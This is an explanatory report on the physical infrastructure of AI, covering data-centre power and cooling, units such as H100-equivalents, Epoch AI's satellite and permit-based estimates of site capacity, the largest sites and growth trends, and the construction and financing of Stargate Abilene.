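# The physical infrastructure of AI: data centres on land, at sea and in orbit, and what they mean for control

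## What is an AI data centre, and how is its size measured?

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers with chips specialised for artificial intelligence, together with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, or custom designs, such as Google's tensor processing units. Companies use these sites to train AI models and then to run them for users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres, counts several buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share an operator or a hardware owner, even if no network connects them.

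The industry usually measures a site's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). A traditional data centre uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), while a large AI centre can exceed 100 MW. At the end of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It had 1,246 MW in operation for its computing equipment alone.

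AI's physical infrastructure matters for policy because outsiders can see and count chips, power supplies and buildings. They cannot do this with software, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy unnoticed.

### From the substation to the outside air

Electricity normally arrives from the public grid at high voltage. Transformers in a substation beside the buildings lower the voltage, and equipment indoors converts the power into the form the computers use. Some operators also build their own power plants. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the company installed gas turbines for that data centre just across the state border in Mississippi and connected a battery facility to the building.

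Data centres have two kinds of backup power. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply take over the moment the main supply fails, and generators, usually diesel, carry the load if the outage lasts. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that operators rarely use either, but cannot reach the reliability they need without them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel emergency generators.

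The power goes to racks, which are cabinets of computers about the size of a large refrigerator. A rack in a conventional data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW), but racks in AI data centres now use far more. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the IEA, traces this increase in Nvidia's racks. In 2020 a rack held 32 chips of about 400 watts each and drew around 13 kW. A Blackwell rack holds 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and draws 130 kW, including the other processors, networking and storage. Nvidia has announced a 600 kW rack in its Rubin line, with a peak draw equal to that of about 65 households.

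Engineers pack the chips together, even though spreading them out would avoid much of this trouble, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. A large model is too much work for one chip, so engineers divide it among many. Short, fast links between the chips reduce delay and electrical losses, and let dozens of them work like a single computer. More network links connect the racks. If those links are slow, expensive chips sit idle until data arrives.

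The chips all compute at once and then all pause to exchange data, so their power draw rises and falls together. Spencer and Singh cite swings of tens of megawatts in less than a second, around half of a site's rated capacity. These swings can damage equipment inside the building and disturb the voltage on the local grid. Capacitors can absorb the fastest swings, which last milliseconds, and batteries can absorb the slower ones.

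Density also strains the wiring. One remedy is to distribute power at 800 volts of direct current instead of the usual 400 volts of alternating current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. Because losses in a cable grow with the square of the current, a cable with a quarter of the copper can then carry the same power with the same loss. Direct current also removes some of the conversion steps between grid and chip. Many sites will still use 400 volts for some time.

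Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Fans and air conditioning can cool a rack that draws 10 kW, but air carries too little heat to cool one that draws 130 kW, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer room.

There are two common ways to remove the heat from there. In the first, a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator) moves the heat into a second water loop that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. In the second, fans blow outside air directly over the chiller's coils, which uses far less water but more electricity. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI estimates could support 200 MW, and the company has since added large arrays of dry coolers. This equipment has to stand outdoors, where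 satellites can photograph it, and much of what the public knows about these sites comes from such pictures.

### Training and inference

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights using a vast amount of data. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a recent frontier run takes around 10²⁶ calculations, and companies use hundreds of thousands of GPUs to finish in a reasonable time. The final training run of Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. This comparison excludes the experiments and abandoned models that precede a final run. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing.

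Inference means running the finished model. A typical chatbot reply takes on the order of 10¹⁴ calculations, so one frontier training run takes roughly as many calculations as a trillion replies. But usage has grown enormously, and AI agents that work through many steps need much more computation per task than a chatbot. Spencer and Singh find that the balance of AI energy use has already shifted decisively to inference.

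Training and inference make different demands on a site. A training run is one job spread across a great many chips, which favours a single campus with a very fast network and a large, steady power supply. Inference is many separate jobs that each need only a small group of chips, so a company can spread them over many sites and send each request to any site with spare capacity.

A data centre's distance from its users matters little for language models. Epoch AI gives the example of a model in Texas and a user in Tokyo, 10,000 km away. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so the trip takes about 50 milliseconds, while the model needs about 10 seconds to write a thousand words. Delay may matter more for self-driving cars and AI-driven video games.

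The same campus can train a model one month and serve customers the next, or do both at once. Companies can also link several campuses by fibre and train across them. In a guide written before any site had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would stay the norm for about two years, but said this was far from clear. Some operators do plan a site around one use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips into a data centre in Inner Mongolia for inference, and currently has no plans to train on them, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (TechNode, 2026).

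### Which megawatts?

A figure in megawatts can refer to several things. IT power is the capacity available to the servers, storage and networking equipment. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a value of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates two versions of it. Ordinary PUE compares the energy that the facility and its computers use over a period, such as a year. Peak PUE compares capacities, and tends to be a little higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. It gives the conversion

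facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run computing at very large scale) and 1.4 for other operators. Measured averages vary more widely. Google reported 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute reported an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more.

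A press report could fairly give the power of the first cluster at Colossus 2 as 210 MW, 239 MW or about 335 MW, depending on what it counts. SpaceX reported in a stock-market filing that the cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. Adding 14% for the remaining IT equipment brings the IT power to 239 MW. With the default peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power would be about 335 MW.

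A site can have a low PUE even if less than half of its electricity reaches the AI chips, because PUE also counts the power used by the servers' ordinary processors, memory and network hardware as computing. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI assumes that total IT power is 1.74 times the power of the AI chips. A site with 100 MW of facility power and a PUE of 1.2 has about 83 MW for IT equipment, of which about 48 MW would go to the chips on that assumption. This fits Ostrovsky's statement that the chips receive less than half of the electricity.

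### Capacity is not consumption

All the figures above are capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw. Actual use is lower because chips are sometimes idle and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity.

Take a site with 1 GW of facility power that runs at 70% on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so it consumes

1 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 6,100 GWh, or 6.1 terawatt-hours (TWh).

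At 60% the result would be 5.3 TWh, and at 80% it would be 7.0 TWh. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, so this campus would need about two-thirds as much electricity as the city. All the world's data centres, AI and otherwise, used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The campus would add about 1.3% to that.

Popular comparisons often treat a site's capacity as if it were a constant draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a 1 GW site with around a million US homes. At Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average American household, 6.1 TWh would supply about 580,000 homes for a year. The two calculations evidently use different figures for household consumption, but the assumption of constant draw explains much of the gap.

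Capacity still matters because a grid operator has to be ready for the peak. The IEA says that data centre operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, so the size of the connection can overstate how much equipment is installed. Plans overstate it further, as at Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where 170 MW of IT power is in operation and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 351 MW for early 2028.

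### Power and computing capacity

Megawatts measure the power supplied to a data centre, but by themselves they do not show how much computing it can do. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia GPU that became a standard chip for AI. It multiplies the number of chips at a site by the peak speed of each, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and divides by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The 110,000 newer processors in Colossus 2's first cluster come to 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each.

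The unit is based on the theoretical maximum operations per second in a chip's data sheet, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same method to estimate Chinese capacity, warns against relying on operations per second alone. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit number format with training in mind, and thinks inference is more likely to use even shorter formats.

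Dividing IT power by H100e gives the power per unit of computing. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of operating capacity in November 2026.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Computing capacity | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 0.84 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 kW |
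| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 kW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2.10 kW |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, so which is larger depends on the unit. Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's IT power but 18 times its computing capacity, because Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e.

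The difference lies mainly in the chips. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, while Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Huawei does not have access to the most advanced manufacturing processes. Chips also improve over time. Spencer and Singh estimate that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30 to 40% a year. An operator that replaces old chips can therefore gain a lot of computing without drawing more power from the grid.

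The 2.5 figure relies on Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, which fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Where Epoch AI lacks a chip count, it works out the number of chips from the IT power, so an error in the power figure carries over into the H100e figure and largely cancels when one is divided by the other. A wrong guess about which chips are in the building would still distort the result. That risk is smaller for Colossus 2, because SpaceX's filing lists the types and numbers of processors.

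Huawei's next chips may not narrow the gap on this measure. Epoch AI expects the Horinger expansion to use the newer Ascend 950 series, and projects 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 2.5 kW per H100e.

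## How many large data centres exist, and how do we know?

No public register lists all the world's data centres. Companies publish some locations and withhold others, and the directories that other groups compile from permits and news reports vary in accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Research firms therefore make their own counts, and the totals depend on what they include. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,360 large data centres at the end of 2025, covering all the large sites of a few big companies. Epoch AI counted 99 in late November 2026 because it included only sites built for AI.

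### Two counts

The 1,360 sites, 580 of them in the United States, belong to 21 cloud and internet companies, according to Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026). They run search engines, online shops, games and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Synergy's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts their share of the world's data centre capacity at 48%. The count therefore leaves out about half of that capacity, which is in companies' own server rooms and in buildings whose owners rent space to smaller customers.

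Synergy Research Group counted 728 hyperscale sites at the end of 2021 and forecast 1,200 by the end of 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts the total at 1,136 at the end of 2024 and says that 137 sites opened that year, which implies about 1,000 at the end of 2023. The total passed the forecast more than a year early, reaching 1,297 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025). Some of the recent growth may come from a longer list of companies, since Synergy tracked 19 in 2024 and 21 in 2025.

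The firm also counts future sites. Its list for hyperscalers alone grew from 504 at the end of 2024 to 803 at the end of 2025. TechInsights, which now owns Synergy, put the number at 915 in *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* (2026). In July 2026, Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gave a figure of almost 1,500, nearly half of them in the United States. The July figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it covers large data centres of every kind of company, including landlords and firms that rent out AI chips. In the United States, it includes the projects of seven hyperscalers and 67 other companies.

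Epoch AI includes any operator's data centres, but only those for AI, and mostly those that began operating in 2024 or later. It counts each campus as one data centre. It estimates that the 99 sites in its count had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power in late November 2026. For comparison, New York City's power demand peaks at 11 GW.

This total has grown quickly, but mainly because researchers have found more sites. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 data centres, all in the United States. It had 75 in early August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and 86 in mid-September. The share of the world's AI computing capacity that it covers rose from about 15% at launch to 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) on 3 December 2026.

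Epoch AI estimates this share by dividing the computing capacity of the sites in its database by that of all AI chips sold, after allowing about three months for buyers to install them. For the end of March 2026, this gave 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million, or 26%. Both numbers are estimates, which helps explain the wide interval.

If the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the known ones, the coverage figure implies a world total of roughly 34 GW of IT power for AI (15.7 ÷ 0.46), with a range of 20 to 52 GW across the coverage interval. The total could be higher if the missing sites use older or less efficient chips.

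Counts of data centres can vary widely with the definition used. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China alone in 2023, while Synergy's list for the same year had only about 1,000 sites worldwide.

The two databases also rank locations differently. Texas has the most sites in Epoch AI's database, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. Its sites outside the United States include campuses in Johor in Malaysia, Batam in Indonesia and Zhangbei in China. TechInsights instead ranks regions by total hyperscale capacity. Northern Virginia and the Beijing area lead that list, with 17% of the world total between them, ahead of Oregon, Iowa and Ohio.

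US data centre construction is shifting inland to places where power is easier to get. Texas and the Midwest held 33% of the country's operating hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025, but Synergy Research Group expects them to receive 53% of the new capacity. In Texas, capacity grew by 71% in a year, compared with 36% worldwide.

### The largest sites

The left half of this table ranks AI data centres by their operating capacity in late November 2026. The right half ranks them by Epoch AI's estimate, as of 6 November 2026, of their capacity when complete. Construction has started at every site in the right half.

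| Operating, late November 2026 | IT power | Projected when complete | IT power | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
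| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

The five largest operating sites have 4.4 GW between them, or 28% of the IT power in the database.

Epoch AI's ranking of the largest operating data centres changed during November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the source of the table's projections, put New Carlisle first on 6 November because it still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it back to first place. The extra 300 MW might be part of a third building that Epoch AI had expected to open in February 2027, or the higher estimate might reflect better evidence about equipment already on the site.

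The revision also affects comparisons with other countries. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus at 7% of that of Colossus 2. With the later figure for Colossus 2, this falls to 5.5%.

Even the newer ranking is uncertain. The top two sites differ by a factor of only 1.2, which is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's power estimates, a factor of 1.4. The estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more reliable than most because of SpaceX's disclosures.

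### How fast the record is growing

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In September 2024 Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, held the record with 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). New Carlisle took it with 300,000 in June 2025, and Fairwater Atlanta with 370,000 that October. Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2 passed a million soon afterwards.

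Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of ten record capacities. Because there were only ten values and each was an estimate, the researchers repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the capacities and dates. The middle 90% of the results showed capacity growing 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which means it doubles every five to ten months. The researchers also think the data probably lack at least one record holder, perhaps outside the United States.

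The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a record of 1,246 MW in November 2026 implies a record of around 170 MW in mid-2024. Better chips explain why computing grew faster than power. Power grew by about 2.3 times a year and computing by 3.3 times, so computing per watt must have improved by around 40% a year. This agrees with Spencer and Singh's estimate of 30 to 40%.

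Neither record is likely to grow steadily over the next two years. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a jump to 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but its fitted line reaches about 5 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would still be below it. Its review of planned sites found no sign that the record would grow faster than the trend before the end of 2028.

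The slowdown looks larger for power. Doubling every ten months from November 2026 would require a site of about 2,500 MW in September 2027. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, Fairwater Wisconsin, is expected to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the power capacity of the largest site will take around 20 months to double. Companies could still speed up or expand their projects, although Epoch AI considers delays more likely.

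Companies can split one data centre campus among several jobs or link several campuses for one job, so the largest campus is not necessarily the largest computer for training a model.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI starts its estimates by finding a site. Its researchers search company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. For example, they learned from a New York Times report that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of Madison County, saw a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like ones Amazon had built in Indiana. The researchers also sometimes find one data centre while looking for another.

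An AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in its combination of large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. A warehouse of the same size has loading bays and trucks instead.

The researchers then look for documents. In the United States a company needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application usually lists how many there are and how much power each supplies. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. The generators can often power the whole site, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of how much power the site needs. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup power than they need to run at full capacity.

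Satellite images show how much of the plan has been built. In free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, each pixel covers a square about 10 metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy images with pixels 30 cm wide or smaller.

The cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can use. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how the cooling capacity of a unit depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate of IT power is then

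IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment must also remove.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these numbers the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building says that its towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

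144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the IT power. If the company has not said which chips it uses, the researchers assume that it installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. For a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, that means Nvidia's B200. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. Each chip in the first cluster at Colossus 2 needs about 2.2 kW, so a site with the same hardware and 100 MW of IT power would hold about 46,000 chips, or 116,000 H100e.

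When a company discloses its chips, researchers can estimate a site's power from them and check the result against other evidence. SpaceX's stock-market filing implies at least 830 MW of server power at Colossus 2 by mid-2026. Epoch AI added 14% for other IT equipment to reach its figure of 946 MW. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW, and the power supply about 900 MW.

### How large are the errors?

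The cooling model is the weakest part of the method. The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, and product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. The model's estimates were very close in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a separate estimate, based for example on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same cases, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

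Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a far larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook a set of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan. They found the mistake because the model's estimate of 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind would be harder to notice.

The best protection against error is to use several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six kinds, including direct reports of its capacity and estimates from its cooling equipment and chips. The resulting figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as its estimate.

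### Horinger, building by building

Outsiders can still learn about a site in a country that publishes less, such as China. Epoch AI has tracked Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using seven high-resolution images, free pictures, Chinese announcements and reports about the chips.

Workers began clearing three areas of land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the areas later had buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI. The third did not, so the researchers leave it out.

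Workers had finished the structure of Building 1 by February 2025, but an image of a finished building does not show whether computers are running inside. The cooling fans provided that evidence. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. Stationary objects line up when the colours are combined, but a turning fan blade moves between recordings and leaves a coloured blur. An image from 11 June 2025 shows such blurs on some of Building 1's fans, so Epoch AI dates the building's start to that day, with 42 MW of IT power.

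In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that Building 1 was still running. Building 4 also had cooling towers, but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. In May, Building 4's fans showed coloured blurs and cars were parked in front, so the researchers counted it as operating. Building 5 followed in August, bringing the site to its present 170 MW.

| Date | Event | Total IT power | Total computing capacity |
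|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 | Building 2 operating (projected) | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 | Building 6 operating (projected) | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

The last two rows depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from an image. For Building 2, the researchers started from a local government notice of completion in September 2026 and added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, they started from a reported capacity of 100,000 Huawei AI chips and reduced it by about a quarter, because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use. They applied the same reduction to the other buildings.

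This adjustment matters because moving fans show only that a building is producing some heat, and a half-empty building could look much the same from above as a full one. The start dates are also approximate, since a building may have been running for weeks or months before a satellite took a usable picture of it.

### What satellites can and cannot show

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, tested how well satellite images work at two sites and compared the images with what companies and local authorities say. The study is not a fully independent check, because its author had helped to annotate images for Epoch AI.

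The first site is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026.

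The second site is Colossus 1. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after local people complained, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. The Federation also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 MW, because it was the same size as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's later figures confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity, based on its cooling, was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

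The study concludes that satellite images are better for following a data centre's construction than for monitoring its operation. Once a building is complete, little changes on the outside. Clouds can block the view for long periods, and a recent high-resolution image costs from several hundred to several thousand dollars. Thermal images may help. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can produce them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the author expects will show useful details of individual buildings.

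Small sites are the largest gap in what is known. Epoch AI says there are many data centres below 100 MW, and that together they could hold a significant share of AI computing. A company can put one in an ordinary office or industrial building, with nothing on the outside to identify it. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large sites from images alone without already knowing roughly where to look.

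The capacity of some large data centres is also hard to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design. The researchers expect the design to become less common because newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

No image shows which chips are inside a building. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that this limits how useful satellite images are for tracking computing power. They added that the number of chips and their electricity use are also hard to determine from above. Epoch AI partly addresses these problems by using sales records and company disclosures, although the sales records can still lead it to identify the wrong chip.

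Who uses a site is often secret too. AI companies rent capacity from Amazon, Oracle and others, and outsiders may not know which customer uses which building. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. An image also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which makes it less useful for checking whether states are keeping an agreement.

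### From announcement to operation

Reports about new data centres often mix operating sites, which can run AI today, with projects that are still planned or under construction. A company may announce a site before it has land or a source of power. Permits describe what it wants to build but do not oblige it to build anything. Construction makes a project much more likely to open, though the company can still stop work, as Microsoft did in January 2025 when it paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin.

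Counts of future sites use different criteria. Epoch AI includes a site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. Synergy's list includes sites still being planned. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres and certifies them, tracks all public proposals for sites of more than 100 MW.

These proposals totalled 36 GW from 2021 to 2023, 89 GW in 2024 and 181 GW in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The combined 306 GW is 15 times the facility power of all the operating sites in Epoch AI's database. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) reports another 84 proposals in the first six months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

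Much of this capacity will probably never exist. By January 2026, Uptime Institute had classified the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024 as follows:

| Status in January 2026 | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| First phases operating | 12% |
| In planning or development, nothing operating yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Cancelled | 3% |

A large data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Many of the 2024 proposals therefore could not have opened by January 2026, so the 12% is not a final completion rate. The share of stalled and uncertain projects is a stronger warning, because it was already four times the share with anything in operation.

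Uptime Institute expects companies to build half of the 377 sites proposed since 2021, and expects half of those to reach their planned power. From this it concludes that operators will use about 25% of the planned power, or 77 GW. The calculation is rough, because the share would be higher if the other completed sites also used some of their planned power. The figure is a forecast by industry analysts, and the projects are too recent for anyone to have measured the final share.

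A data centre's announced capacity can be far larger than the capacity operating or expected within a few years. Uptime Institute lists Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 7,000 MW. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. That would be about 2,000 MW of facility power, or 28% of the announced figure. Meta may build the rest later. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI expected no AI computing to be operating there at the start of December 2026.

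## How is a gigawatt campus built and paid for?

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, took about 29 months to grow from bare ground to 824 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Several companies shared the cost. One provided the land, another put up the buildings, a third bought the chips, and OpenAI pays to use the chips.

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites with a planned total of more than 9 GW of facility power by 2029.

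### Abilene, building by building

Developers first planned the site as a cryptocurrency mine, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Workers began clearing land for the first two of the eight AI buildings in May 2024. By the end of June 2025, Building 1 looked almost finished, and Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips. Three months later, the building was fully operational, with about 50,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs to a rack, workers would have installed an average of about eight racks a day over those three months.

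| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | Computing capacity | Capital cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | $31.2 billion |

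Oracle confirmed the first six buildings on an earnings call on 10 September 2026, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated those dates by comparing construction progress. In March 2026 Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had the previous September, and the researchers assumed it would start seven months after that stage. Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after that stage, so the same reasoning would put Building 8's start in late November.

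The researchers had already been too optimistic once, in mid-April 2026, when they counted four buildings as operating because the outsides looked complete. Days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction and a delay for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

### Landowner, developer, chip owner, user

Lancium, a Texas company, found the land and provides the power infrastructure. It raised $600 million for the first 1.2 GW, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe, a data centre developer, put up the buildings and leases them to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips and runs the capacity for OpenAI, which owns none of the real estate, according to the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel, an industry database.

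This arrangement spares OpenAI from raising the $31 billion itself. It also makes each company depend on the next one's payments. If OpenAI used less than it had promised, Oracle would still have the chips and a lease with Crusoe.

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to about 2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) attributes the decision partly to a failure to agree on financing and to winter weather that had disrupted the liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days. It also cites the wait of about a year for power to the extra buildings, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Rubin. OpenAI said only that it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. The eight-building campus went ahead, and Microsoft took the adjoining site, with two buildings and a 900 MW power plant.

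### How long does it take?

Abilene's build time is in the middle of the known range. In November 2025 Epoch AI found that large US sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, although some of those dates were still projections. At 147 MW of facility power per building, Abilene passes 1 GW with its seventh building, about 2.4 years after workers began clearing the land. The November 2025 forecast for reaching 1 GW was July 2026, so the site was about four months late.

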